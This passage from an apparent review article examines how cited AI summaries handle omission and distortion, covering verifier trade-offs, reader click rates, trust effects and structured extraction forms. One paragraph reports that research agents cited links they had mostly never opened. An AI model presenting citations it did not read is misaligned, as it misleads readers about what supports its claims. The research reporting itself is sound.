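Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First and with a single prompt that asked the same model for a summary with passage-level citations, as in ALCE. Three graduate students in computational linguistics checked 255 claims from each system.

| System | Claims fully supported | Mean time to check a claim |
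|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 seconds |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 seconds |

Shorter citations account for most of the time saved, because Attribute First already reduces checking time to 14 seconds without extracting claims. CAMS takes about 65 seconds longer than the single prompt to produce a summary and costs about eight times as much. A reader who checks at least three claims saves more time than the extra wait takes.

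The students saw only the cited text. This makes the comparison fair, but the 89% measures support by the linked text, not faithfulness to the whole source. A citation that stops too early can mislead just as a shortened quotation can, so the study would have missed some distortions. It also didn't separate the distortions it counted from fabrications.

CAMS did better on a task that comes closer to measuring omission. Guan used 245 news stories, each with about ten articles, and two annotators identified conflicts in which articles gave incompatible accounts of the same detail. A summary received credit only if it gave both sides and attributed each to an article that reported it. CAMS did this for 61% of the conflicts, Attribute First for 22% and the single prompt for 18%. CAMS also included 58% of the facts on which the articles diverged, and Attribute First included 47%.

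The list of conflicts was fixed, so a longer summary couldn't raise its score just by adding claims, and Guan gave all systems matching length limits. This is good evidence that CAMS reduces one kind of omission. It doesn't show that the links are responsible, because CAMS also follows a fixed rule to report both sides of any conflict it selects. A review of several papers with different results might benefit in the same way, though this is an inference. A summary of a single paper would benefit less, because the paper's most important limitations seldom contradict its results.

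### What filtering removes

Suppose a draft summary of the bug-detector paper contains all five key facts and the invented claim that the detector runs in real time. Its precision is 5/6 and its fact coverage is 5/5. A filter deletes the invented claim, but it also deletes "The authors did not test it on naturally occurring bugs", because the model cited a paragraph about the planted bugs that doesn't support that sentence. Precision rises to 4/4, but fact coverage falls to 4/5 because the summary has lost the fact the programmers most needed.

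Guan's results show this trade-off. The table gives scores for each system's summaries before and after they went through CAMS's verifier, which tried to repair failed sentences and deleted those it couldn't.

| System | Citation precision | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 59% → 64% | 0.66 → 0.49 |
| Attribute First | 76% → 77% | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| CAMS | 77% → 84% | 0.62 → 0.60 |

The single prompt gained five points of precision but lost about a quarter of its coverage score. CAMS gained more precision and lost much less coverage. Guan attributes this to CAMS writing its sentences from claims that are already tied to a place in the source, so the verifier can usually repair a bad link and keep the sentence.

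The unfiltered single prompt has the highest coverage score in the table. At its normal settings, CAMS therefore had better support but slightly lower coverage than an ordinary cited summary. An LLM judge gave these scores without a list of key facts, and such judges are poor at noticing omissions. The fall from 0.66 to 0.49 is probably too large to be an artifact of the judging, but the difference between 0.66 and 0.60 may not mean much.

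A developer can also choose how much coverage to give up. Raising the threshold in CAMS's selection step makes the summary more faithful but less complete. Guan varied this threshold and adjusted the other systems' lengths or evidence budgets to compare them at equal coverage. Faithfulness here is the AlignScore, an entailment-based measure from 0 to 1. CAMS scored about 0.10 higher than Attribute First at a coverage of 0.68 and about 0.07 higher below 0.50, so the tradeoff between coverage and faithfulness differs between systems. However, the comparison stops at a coverage of 0.68, and readers who worry about omissions will want higher coverage.

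### Training a model to cite: sui-1

In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher coverage by training a model to write cited summaries. They gave every sentence in a document a random-looking code of eight characters, had a stronger model write summaries with these codes after its claims, and discarded summaries with invalid codes. They then trained Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, on about 22,000 examples. Nearly three quarters were in German, many of them based on parliamentary documents.

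On 225 test examples, an LLM judge answered yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether it covered the document's main points and whether it avoided unsupported facts.

| Model | Covered the main points | Avoided unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 before training | 12.6% | 90.5% |
| sui-1 | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| Unnamed commercial model | 70.5% | 95.8% |

These percentages count summaries that passed, so 60.0% doesn't mean that sui-1 kept 60% of the key facts. The improvement is large, but the training examples also taught the model to be specific and to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same summaries without citations. The untrained model's sample output consists mostly of vague remarks about "important points", which leaves a lot of room for improvement of any kind. The score for unsupported facts, which should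 have risen if citations had made the model more careful, did not change.

### Flagging claims instead of deleting them

The downside of a filter also depends on which model does the checking. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They used answers based on scientific papers, so their results are more relevant to technical summaries than results from news. They ran four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, both with a plain prompt and with the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that answer research questions with citations.

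The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier and the system. Most of the increase under strict verifiers came from false rejections. Goo and colleagues tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labeled:

| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
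| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

A system that deleted every claim the DeBERTa model rejected would have lost three quarters of the valid claims in this test. These claims were harder than most of those in the systems' own answers, so the loss would usually be smaller, but most of the deleted claims would still be true. The verifiers also disagreed about which claims to reject. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, one verifier accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

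Goo and colleagues therefore built a guard that keeps every sentence. If a cited passage doesn't seem to support a claim, the guard searches the other passages the system had already retrieved, and changes the citation only if the verifier accepts one of them. Otherwise, it marks the sentence as unverified. In one case, a model cited a paper for the claim that unsupervised fine-tuning might need further alignment training. The cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval, and no other retrieved passage supported the claim, so the guard flagged it. Readers can ignore a flagged sentence or check it themselves, and the summary's fact coverage doesn't fall.

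The guard needs a cutoff for the verifier's support score. To set it, the researchers collect citations that people have labeled as unsupported, sort them from the lowest score to the highest, and use the score at position k:

k = (number of labeled citations + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

With 99 labeled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. The guard flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score among the labeled ones. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations if they resemble the labeled ones.

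That condition is hard to meet. Goo and colleagues first set the cutoff using passages from the right paper that had little to do with the claim, which were easy to reject. When they applied the same cutoff to unsupported claims whose cited passages were on the right topic, it caught only 37% of them. Distortions usually belong to this harder group. A passage reporting that a detector found 45 of 50 planted bugs is plainly relevant to the claim "The detector finds 90% of bugs", so a guard calibrated on easy examples would probably accept the claim. The researchers restored the target by using harder examples to set the cutoff, but people then had more citations to review.

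## Whether links let readers recover what was left out

A citation supports only the claim beside it, but in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (2026), Spitale and Germani argue that readers can also follow links to context the summary omits. They call for AI tools to report *recoverability*, meaning how easily a reader can get from a summary to what it left out. The essay reports no new experiments, so most of the evidence for or against its premises comes from other studies.

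### The argument for links

The argument has four premises:

1. Summaries save time by leaving things out, but past a certain point, cuts remove the conditions under which a finding holds.
2. Those conditions are part of the finding, so removing them changes the claim.
3. The length at which a summary becomes unusable depends on the reader and the question.
4. Links let the reader restore the missing conditions, so a summary with links can be shorter before it becomes unusable.

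Spitale and Germani express the value of a summary of length L as:

V(L) = R(L)·U(L)/C(L)

Recovery, R(L), is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from a summary of length L. It rises steeply with length and then levels off. The attention needed to read the summary, C(L), keeps rising. Usability, U(L), is whether the reader can act on the summary. It stays near 1 while the text includes the necessary conditions and drops sharply when the length falls below a threshold, L*. Links lower this threshold, so a shorter summary can still be usable.

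This is a model, not a measurement. The essay gives no units for these terms and no data on where L* lies. The invented numbers below show how the formula works, with cost in minutes at a reading speed of 200 words per minute:

| Length | R | U | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 100 words | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 25 words | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.24 |

The formula leaves out the time a reader spends following links. Suppose that following two links from the 25-word summary raises R to 0.6 and U to 1. If each link takes nine seconds, the average time to check a CAMS claim, V is about 1.4 with that time included, and the short summary is better than the 100-word one. If each link takes 31 seconds, the average for the single prompt in the same study, V is about 0.5 and the 100-word summary is better. Links therefore justify a shorter summary only if they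 are quick to follow.

A bigger problem is that the formula makes usability depend on length alone, when usability also depends on which facts the summary keeps. "It found 45 of 50 planted bugs and misflagged 40 of 200 clean files" has 14 words, like the third bug-detector summary, but would help the programmers much more. Spitale and Germani also blame lost context for the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. But changing "found" to "finds" doesn't shorten a summary, so many of those overgeneralizations had little to do with compression.

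### Three measures of recoverability

Spitale and Germani propose that tools report three measures with each summary:

- **Coverage** is the share of the summary's claims that link to a source, or citation coverage in the terms used here.
- **Depth** is the effort needed to get from a claim to the evidence. A link to a forty-page report does badly on this measure, and a link to the exact passage does well.
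- **Warrant** is whether the source supports the claim once the reader gets there.

None of these requires knowing L*, so a tool could report them without knowing who will read the summary or why. Spitale and Germani think current systems fail on warrant, since the links deep research agents provide, even when they work, often lead to pages that don't support the claims.

All three measures apply only to claims in the summary, so the third bug-detector summary could do well on each without mentioning the false alarms. Spitale and Germani ask in their abstract that tools report "how recoverable their omissions are", but these measures show only how easily a reader can reach the evidence for the claims that remain.

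### What a link can reach

A link helps a reader recover an omitted fact when that fact is in the linked passage. If "The detector finds 90% of bugs" links to the sentence "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs that we planted in Python files", the reader learns that the bugs were planted and that the files were in Python. But no claim in the summary links to the false-alarm rate, which may be in a separate table, or to the admission that nobody tested the detector on real bugs, which may be several pages later.

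The fourth premise is therefore strongest when a summary keeps a claim but cuts its conditions, which is a distortion as well as an omission. It is much weaker when a whole fact is missing, because the reader will find it only if it is near a linked passage. More precise links could even make this less likely, because a link to a single highlighted sentence is quick to check but shows the reader less of the surrounding text than they would see by searching the whole section. This follows from how the links work, but the essay doesn't test it.

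### When the alternative is reading nothing

Critics of AI summaries often compare them with what an expert would have written. Spitale and Germani, who count themselves among these critics, say the strongest objection to their argument is that readers more often choose between a summary and nothing, so even a summary that overstates a finding might be better than none. They also acknowledge that models sometimes match experts, citing a study in which ten physicians judged summaries by the best adapted models equivalent to those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

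One reply is that tasks differ in how much a summary needs to include. Someone deciding whether a paper belongs in a review mainly needs to know the direction of its findings, so a very short summary may be enough. The physicians had the background to interpret the clinical summaries, but even an informed reader can't guess the conditions under which a new research finding holds.

This explains why the same summary can suit one task and not another, but it doesn't show that an unusable summary is worse than none. None of the terms in their formula can be negative, so V can't fall below zero, which is presumably the value of reading nothing. In practice, a misleading summary can do harm. Programmers who read "The detector finds 90% of bugs" may adopt a tool whose alerts are mostly false, when they would otherwise have kept working as before.

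The comparison also changes if the reader would otherwise have looked at sources. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 participants learned about topics such as gardening and health. Those who used chatbot summaries learned faster than those who used web search, but their knowledge was shallower and they gave fewer concrete facts afterwards.

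Spitale and Germani are most concerned about summaries being reused. A researcher might save a summary made for screening papers in a reference manager, and a colleague might later use it in a grant proposal or a clinical guideline. The colleague needs more context and can't tell that the summary was never meant to provide it. Checking the summary against its source when it was first made wouldn't reveal the problem, because the summary was adequate for its original purpose.

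They stress that this is a prediction, since nobody has tracked an AI summary from its first use to its last. But they cite a precedent from before language models, Greenberg's 2009 analysis of the citations around a single claim. It found that authors had turned hypotheses into facts merely by citing them, and that the resulting distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications. This happened even though the authors cited sources that readers could have checked. Links can help later readers of a summary only if the links survive each round of copying and somebody follows them.

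### How often readers open citations

Most people searching the web don't follow the links in AI summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, collected in March 2025, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of the adults' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results. About 1% of visits to result pages with an overview led to a click on a source cited in it.

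The study counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, so the true figure may be a little higher. Researchers may also open more than 1% of citations, because a decision based on a technical paper matters more than many web searches do.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, defined checking much more loosely, counting a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which revealed a web address. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

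The closest evidence for technical literature comes from *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a small study in which 15 graduate and medical students reviewed the evidence for claims in AI answers based on scientific papers. In the comparison condition, the students also had ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about the cited papers. They "overwhelmingly skipped" the answer's own citation links and went straight to ChatDOC, then followed the links in its responses. The students did consult the sources, but the researchers had told them to review the evidence.

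The systems that write cited reports often don't open the pages either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 had opened 0.2% to 2.3% of the links it cited, depending on the data set, and OpenAI's Sol had opened 16% to 30%. The agents cited mostly from search results. A reader who opens one of these links may therefore find conditions that the model never saw, which makes the links more useful to the few people who follow them.

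### Whether citations raise trust regardless of quality

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. The researchers report that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but more than answers with none.

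The gain in trust from random citations disappeared among answers that people checked. These had a mean trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. People may have lost trust when they saw an irrelevant web address, or those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose whether to check.

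The effect on trust may also depend on the setting. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four source displays with a version that showed no sources. It found limited effects on credibility and satisfaction, but a sidebar that kept the sources in view made people agree more with claims about the topic.

In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), He and Liu found an advantage for the same kind of display. Their 372 participants wrote short essays on policy questions with a chatbot's help. Sources appeared behind a button, on cards that opened when the mouse passed over a citation, in a list after the answer, or in a sidebar aligned with the text. The cards made it easy to check sources while working. When answers had many citations, the sidebar group scored higher on critical thinking, as judged by software. Participants had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show how many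 would have looked at sources unprompted.

These studies didn't measure whether readers thought an answer was complete. If citations raise trust in a whole summary, readers could be less likely to suspect an omission in a fully cited one, but this is an inference.

### Showing readers what they might have missed

When a reader clicks on a sentence in an answer, Kambhamettu and colleagues' own system splits the sentence into atomic claims. For each claim, it shows excerpts that support or contradict the claim, taken from all the papers the answer cites. The reader can then open the paper at the relevant passage.

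The 15 students reviewed one claim with this design and another with ChatDOC, spending ten minutes on each, and then rewrote each claim from memory. An outside PhD student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which system the writer had used. The mean grade was 4.00 with the new design and 2.87 with ChatDOC, and the mean grades for faithfulness to the evidence were also 4.00 and 2.87. After using the new design, the students correctly answered 51.3% of questions about whether they had seen particular pieces of evidence, compared with 17.3% after using ChatDOC. The researchers acknowledge that these questions favored their design, because they chose the evidence from its list.

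This is good evidence that showing excerpts helps people correct a claim they are already examining. But showing excerpts starts from a claim in the summary, as does the search for counterevidence that Menick and colleagues suggested, so it could easily miss the false alarms.

A display can instead start from the source. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a map that places documents with similar content near one another. It then adds each sentence of the summary at a weighted average of the documents' positions:

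position of a sentence = sum of (document's weight × document's position)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for documents that contribute more to the sentence. A group of documents with no sentences nearby may be missing from the summary. In the researchers' example, the sentences summarizing 60 news articles clustered around business stories, and 26 articles about dark matter and experimental aircraft engines had none nearby.

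Eighteen people then tried three layouts: this map, another that arranged documents to follow the order of the summary, and a plain list. All three had the same links between claims and evidence. Participants completed an average of 8.61 of ten tasks correctly with either map and 6.33 with the list. The maps helped most with identifying the topics in the sources and estimating how many documents covered each one, so links alone left readers knowing less about what the sources contained. The maps made little difference to finding contradicted or unsupported claims.

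However, no task required participants to find an omitted topic. In the closest task, participants judged whether the summary discussed one topic more than others. They were 28 percentage points more accurate on this task with the content map than with the list, but accuracy did not differ significantly overall among the three layouts. Each collection also combined two unrelated subjects, which probably made gaps easier to see than in a set of papers on one subject.

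The map can also hide an omission. If a sentence draws equally on two distant groups of documents, its average position is halfway between them, which may be next to a third group that the summary ignores.

A similar map of passages within a single paper might show that no sentence in the summary came from the limitations section. It would be less useful for finding small omissions, because a sentence about "bugs" and one about "planted bugs" would appear in almost the same place on it. Both points are inferences from a study of news.

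### Reading the source first

Readers who already know a source may see no need to open a link. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well people's memory of a video withstands a misleading summary. Participants watched an animation in which a car passed either a stop sign or a yield sign and hit a pedestrian (Techno-Science, *ChatGPT can alter your memories*). One or two days later, they read a ChatGPT-generated summary that named either the correct sign or the other one. The error was deliberate (volny.centrum.cz, *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*), so the experiment doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake.

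The researchers then asked the 328 participants which sign they had seen in the video. The paper's main result, quoted by The National, is that 83.6% answered correctly after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one. The accurate summary may have caused some of the gap by refreshing people's memories. Being told that the text came from an AI made no significant difference. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% were correct when told that an AI had written it and 43.4% when told that a person had.

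The participants had to rely on memory, like a reader who doesn't reopen the paper. The result suggests that people who have read a paper still need to follow the link, although this is an inference from a short video to technical text. The experiment also tested a changed detail, which is a distortion rather than an omission. The researchers measured omission separately and found that 19 of 20 summaries by ChatGPT and Gemini didn't mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. The memory experiment doesn't show whether readers of such a summary would forget the collision.

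## Fixed forms for results, scope and limitations

The video summaries left out the collision and gave no sign that anything was missing. A form can make such a gap visible. In *structured extraction*, a person decides in advance which facts readers will need and gives each one a named field, such as "sample", "comparison" or "failures". The model fills in the fields before or instead of writing a summary. If it finds nothing for a field, the reader sees that the field is empty.

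A form also partly replaces a key-fact list, because whoever writes it has to decide what the summary is for. The same fields apply to every paper of that type, whereas a key-fact list or a new set of questions covers only one paper. Models can fill in such forms fairly accurately, but there is much less evidence that a form makes them omit less than they would in ordinary prose.

### A form for the bug detector

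Suppose the programmers write a form with eight fields, and a model fills it in from the bug-detector paper. The programmers would see only the first two columns of this table:

| Field | The model's entry | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 50 bugs | 50 bugs and 200 clean files |
| Where the bugs came from | Planted by the authors | The same |
| Setting | Python code | The same |
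| Comparison with other detectors | | Nothing |
| Bugs found | 45 of 50 | The same |
| Uncertainty of that figure | | Nothing |
| False alarms and other failures | | False alarms on 40 of 200 clean files |
| Limitations the authors state, including what they didn't test | No test on naturally occurring bugs | The same |

Unlike readers of the third bug-detector summary, the programmers can see from the blank that they have no figure for false alarms, so they know to search the paper for one.

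The entry for the sample is filled in but leaves out the 200 clean files, which shows that a completed field can hide an omission just as a sentence can.

A form might also reduce distortion, because the model is less likely to drop the origin of the bugs and the programming language if each has its own field. But separate fields also make it easier to lose a result's conditions later. If the programmers copy only the "Bugs found" entries for ten detectors into a spreadsheet, 45 of 50 planted bugs may end up beside another paper's figure for real bugs. Putting the conditions in the same field as the result would avoid this. Both the benefit and the risk are inferences, because none of the studies below measured distortion with and without a form.

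### Three reasons for a gap

The three blank fields look alike, but only the one for false alarms is an omission. The model was right to leave the other two empty because the paper contains no comparison and no measure of uncertainty. A form can also have gaps that don't show up as blanks. If the programmers hadn't thought of false alarms when they wrote this one, it would have had no field for them and would have looked more complete.

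To distinguish facts a paper doesn't report from facts the model missed, a developer can tell the model to write "not reported" when it looks for something and doesn't find it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to OpenAI models filling in forms from papers on Long COVID. The model returned −1 if a paper didn't state what type of sample the researchers had collected, and "NA" if a question about a laboratory technique didn't apply because the researchers hadn't used it.

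However, "not reported" is a claim about the whole paper, and no quotation can establish it. A model that overlooks the false alarms may well write "not reported", so a reader who needs the figure still has to search the paper.

Allowing blanks may also prevent fabrication. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* gave models a fixed phrase to return when an abstract contained no findings, so that they wouldn't invent any. But the scoring treated this phrase like any other summary, so a model got no special credit for using it correctly.

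*MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) does give credit for a correct blank. Its form has 16 fields for abstracts of melanoma trials, from the number of participants to the funding. A medical student filled it in for 152 abstracts, following guidelines that dermatologists had reviewed. The abstracts had content for 1,799 of the 2,432 possible entries, so about a quarter of the correct entries are blank. Two of the scores, recall and precision, compare a model's entry with the student's. Recall works like fact coverage, with the student's atomic claims as the key facts. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the student's entry supports.

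If the model's and the student's entries are both blank, the model gets full marks. If only the model's is blank, it counts as an omission, and if only the student's is blank, the model has filled in something that isn't there. Recall is automatically 1 whenever the student's entry is blank, so a model that left the whole form empty would have an average recall of 26% over all 2,432 entries. Reporting recall separately for the 1,799 entries with content would avoid this problem.

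Each field also has a minimum content. The entry for participants must include their number and disease, and the entry for an outcome must include a value. A rule like this could catch "50 bugs" in the form above if it also required the number of clean files. It works less well when people disagree about what belongs in a field. When a second annotator repeated part of the work, the kappa for agreement on which sentences were relevant was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but only 0.44 for the comparator. In trials of combined treatments, the comparison group is often unclear.

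### Forms without a field for limitations

None of Chu and colleagues' 16 fields covers limitations. That may suit abstracts, which have little room for limitations, but a reader could easily mistake 16 completed fields for a full account of a trial.

Other fixed structures have the same gap. *Discourse-Aware Scientific Paper Recommendation via QA-Style Summarization and Multi-Level Contrastive Learning* (2025) divides each summary into objective, method, result and conclusion. These four may be enough for recommending papers, which is its purpose. One of the prompts in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI* specifies headings for key findings, definitions, an introduction, the main content and a conclusion. It also excludes the paper's Methods and Results sections from the summary. In the bug-detector paper, those sections would probably describe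 the planted bugs and the false alarms.

The prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) is better. It tells the model to preserve hedges, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and its last required element is the broader significance of the work, including any limitations that the authors acknowledge. But a model could fill that element by discussing only significance, and no blank would show that the limitations were missing. A separate field for limitations would prevent this.

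### How often a model misses a field

Cox and colleagues provide the most detailed count of errors in completed forms. They had already reviewed by hand the research on how Long COVID affects patients' metabolites, the small molecules the body makes and uses. They then had AI models repeat three stages of the review. The models decided which papers qualified, answered 22 questions about the risk of bias in each of the 33 qualifying papers, and extracted 23 details from each one, such as the number of participants and their symptoms. One screening step used o1-preview, and every other step used o3-mini, a smaller model.

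The models made 164 errors. Some errors belong to more than one category, and the table leaves out the four smallest. The last column is based on the roughly 2,300 answers that the three stages required.

| Type of error | Number | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of information in the source | 83 | 50.6% | 3.6% |
| Misinterpretation | 49 | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 22 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
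| Invention | 14 | 8.5% | 0.6% |

Omission was the most common error, but it affected few answers. Misinterpretation is similar to distortion, although some of the misinterpretations were of the question rather than the paper. Mean accuracy across the questions was 92.0%. For comparison, Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Clark and colleagues in which the median share of incorrect extractions in earlier studies was 14%.

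For the extraction stage alone, mean accuracy was also 92.0%, but it varied widely between fields. o3-mini made no mistakes about the country of a study or the participants' height and weight. It was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after infection people had joined the study, and most of its errors in that field were omissions. The researchers suspect that inconsistent wording caused them, because one paper called this "time after exposure [months]" and another "days after infection sampled".

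The programmers could have the same trouble. If the bug-detector paper said that the tool had a specificity of 80%, meaning that it raised no alarm on 160 of the 200 clean files, a model told to find "false alarms" might leave that field blank. Listing synonyms in the instructions for each field might help, but the study didn't test this.

Some of the omissions may have had other causes. o3-mini wasn't trained to extract data from images, so it could miss facts that appeared only in figures. It also read the full papers through a file-search tool, which may not have returned every relevant passage. A newer model that reads the whole paper, including the figures, might do better.

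These results come from research papers, so they are more relevant to technical summaries than results from clinical notes are. However, the study covered only 33 papers on one topic and did not include a version of the task without a form. It shows that models sometimes omit facts when filling in a form, but not whether they would have omitted more in prose.

### Reporting checklists

CONSORT lists what a report of a randomized trial should contain, and STROBE does the same for observational studies. These lists could serve as ready-made forms for summaries, since their items don't depend on what one reader happens to think of.

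Cox and colleagues did something close to this. They recommend CONSORT and STROBE to authors, but for the model they adapted an existing tool for assessing metabolite studies, which includes items from the field's own reporting standards. Mean accuracy over the 22 questions was 91.9% (range 81.8% to 100%).

Even a blank on a checklist can be informative. For example, one question is whether the researchers used quality-control samples, which laboratories measure repeatedly to check that their results are stable. The possible answers are that they did and showed the results were reproducible, that they did without showing this, or that the paper doesn't report any. The last answer counts as a high risk of bias. Similarly, knowing that the bug-detector paper lacks a comparison is useful when choosing a detector.

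Many checklist items record only whether a paper reports something. In Cox and colleagues' form, sample collection counts as described if the paper gives at least one detail, such as the type of tube. A model could correctly answer "yes" to "Does the paper report false alarms?" without giving the programmers the figure of 40 in 200. Each such item therefore needs a second field for what the paper reports.

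### A form with 77 questions

Kokkas and colleagues also used a form to compare how four models and human experts assessed papers about a virus and breast cancer. The form has 77 questions about each paper, 40 of which require free-text answers. The questions cover the paper's reliability, methods and strength of evidence, and whether its findings meet ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. People typically needed more than two hours to complete the form for one paper.

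Overall, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The two Gemini models agreed less well, mainly because they too often rated papers as meeting the criteria. But all four models' free-text answers, as described earlier, had many omissions, though few or no hallucinations or distortions.

All the hallucinations and distortions were in answers about methods and limitations. For instance, GPT-5 Nano misread a table of counts and claimed that a study lacked appropriate controls when it had them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash misunderstood a quality-control step. No other models made such errors, and these two had none in common, so comparing their answers might have exposed the mistakes. Comparison would be less useful for finding omissions, because the models tended to leave out the same points about methods. The two models made only nine errors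 in total, which is weak evidence that their errors usually differ.

A weakness of the form is that many questions depend on the answer to an earlier one. One question is whether the paper contradicts itself, and the next is what the contradictions are. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the first, it can leave the second blank without breaking any rule, and the reader won't know that it missed something. A human reviewer found 13 contradictions in the papers, and the models working from full papers found only one of them.

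When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. They conclude that the papers' length was the main obstacle, which suggests filling in each field from a short part of the paper. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) writes biomedical abstracts in a similar way, giving the model one section at a time with an instruction for that type of section.

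The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, though. The researchers could choose the right passages only because somebody had already found the contradictions. A model that fills in the results field from the results section alone would also miss relevant facts in the methods section, such as where the bugs came from.

### Stated and inferred limitations

The bug-detector paper states one limitation, that the tool was not tested on naturally occurring bugs. A critic could add that planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones, and that a sample of 50 is small. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%.

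These criticisms are useful, but they aren't in the paper. If a summary attributes them to the authors, that attribution is fabricated even if the criticisms are true. A form should have one field for limitations the authors state, with a quotation for each, and another for limitations the model infers. A program can check that the quotations appear in the paper, but someone who knows the subject has to judge the inferences.

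In Kokkas and colleagues' form, the question about limitations is whether the paper has any as evidence about the virus and breast cancer. Answering it takes critical judgment, and the form has no separate field for the limitations that authors state. The experts' answers had little in common with one another. The models listed much the same limitations for every paper, with small changes to suit the context, and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. The models sometimes listed an important limitation that the experts had missed, and some of their points required outside knowledge, such as the risk that genetic material in preserved tissue had degraded, making a virus harder to detect.

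Models often add criticism even without a form. Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, compared short annotations of 15 highly cited papers. Two people and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each annotated every paper. Two assessors then judged the annotations, including whether each one discussed both the quality of the work and its place in the literature:

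| | ChatGPT | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and context both present, first assessor | 73% | 27% |
| Quality and context both present, second assessor | 80% | 10% |
| At least one error, first assessor | 36% | 17% |
| At least one error, second assessor | 64% | 27% |

The assessors counted quality and context as present even if what the annotation said about them was wrong. ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" in six of its 15 annotations because the papers were reviews without a systematic search, but the researchers say the correct term was publication bias. It also annotated a paper about diagnosing jaw disorders as if it were about human papillomavirus. People and ChatGPT did not differ significantly in how well they covered the main points.

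The comparison has some weaknesses. ChatGPT's annotations averaged 113 words, compared with 90 for the human ones, so they had more room for both context and errors. The second assessor correctly guessed the source of 43 of ChatGPT's 45 annotations, so hiding the source did little to prevent bias. The first assessor had written the prompts for ChatGPT-5.

Still, the results suggest that a required field for quality would probably make people discuss quality more often. ChatGPT already discussed it in most cases, but its problem was accuracy, which a required field doesn't address.

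### Does a form reduce omission?

Answering this requires the same model to summarize the same papers with and without a form. Several studies come close.

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* used three modes of GPT-5 to extract data into fixed fields and summarize articles for the same review. In Deep Research mode, GPT-5 extracted only 11% of the outcomes on the form and summarized only eight articles, but those summaries contained useful quantitative detail. In the other two modes, it correctly identified when data were absent but was often vague about methods and numbers. The study assessed the extraction results and the summaries differently, so it doesn't show which format kept more of the same facts.

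Three other studies varied the instructions. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compared two sets of instructions for writing patients' discharge advice. It gives examples of omissions and hallucinations but doesn't estimate how often they occurred. *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* ran a simple and an extended prompt on the same papers, but the extended prompt was mainly intended to make the text readable at a sixth-grade level. The study of environmental health summaries compared a narrative of up to 600 words, a bulleted list of up to 300 words and a version with headings. Participants discussed which features they preferred.

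*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* reports completeness scores of 0.92 for a model's summaries of newborns' hospital stays and 0.67 for summaries written by clinicians. The researchers scored the summaries field by field, but they compared a model with clinicians, so the result doesn't show whether the same model would have omitted more without the fields.

None of these studies therefore shows that a form reduces omission, and several show that omissions remain. The evidence on fabrication has the same gap. Kokkas and colleagues suggest that their form may explain why hallucinations were so rare, but every model in their study used the form, so they had no comparison without it.

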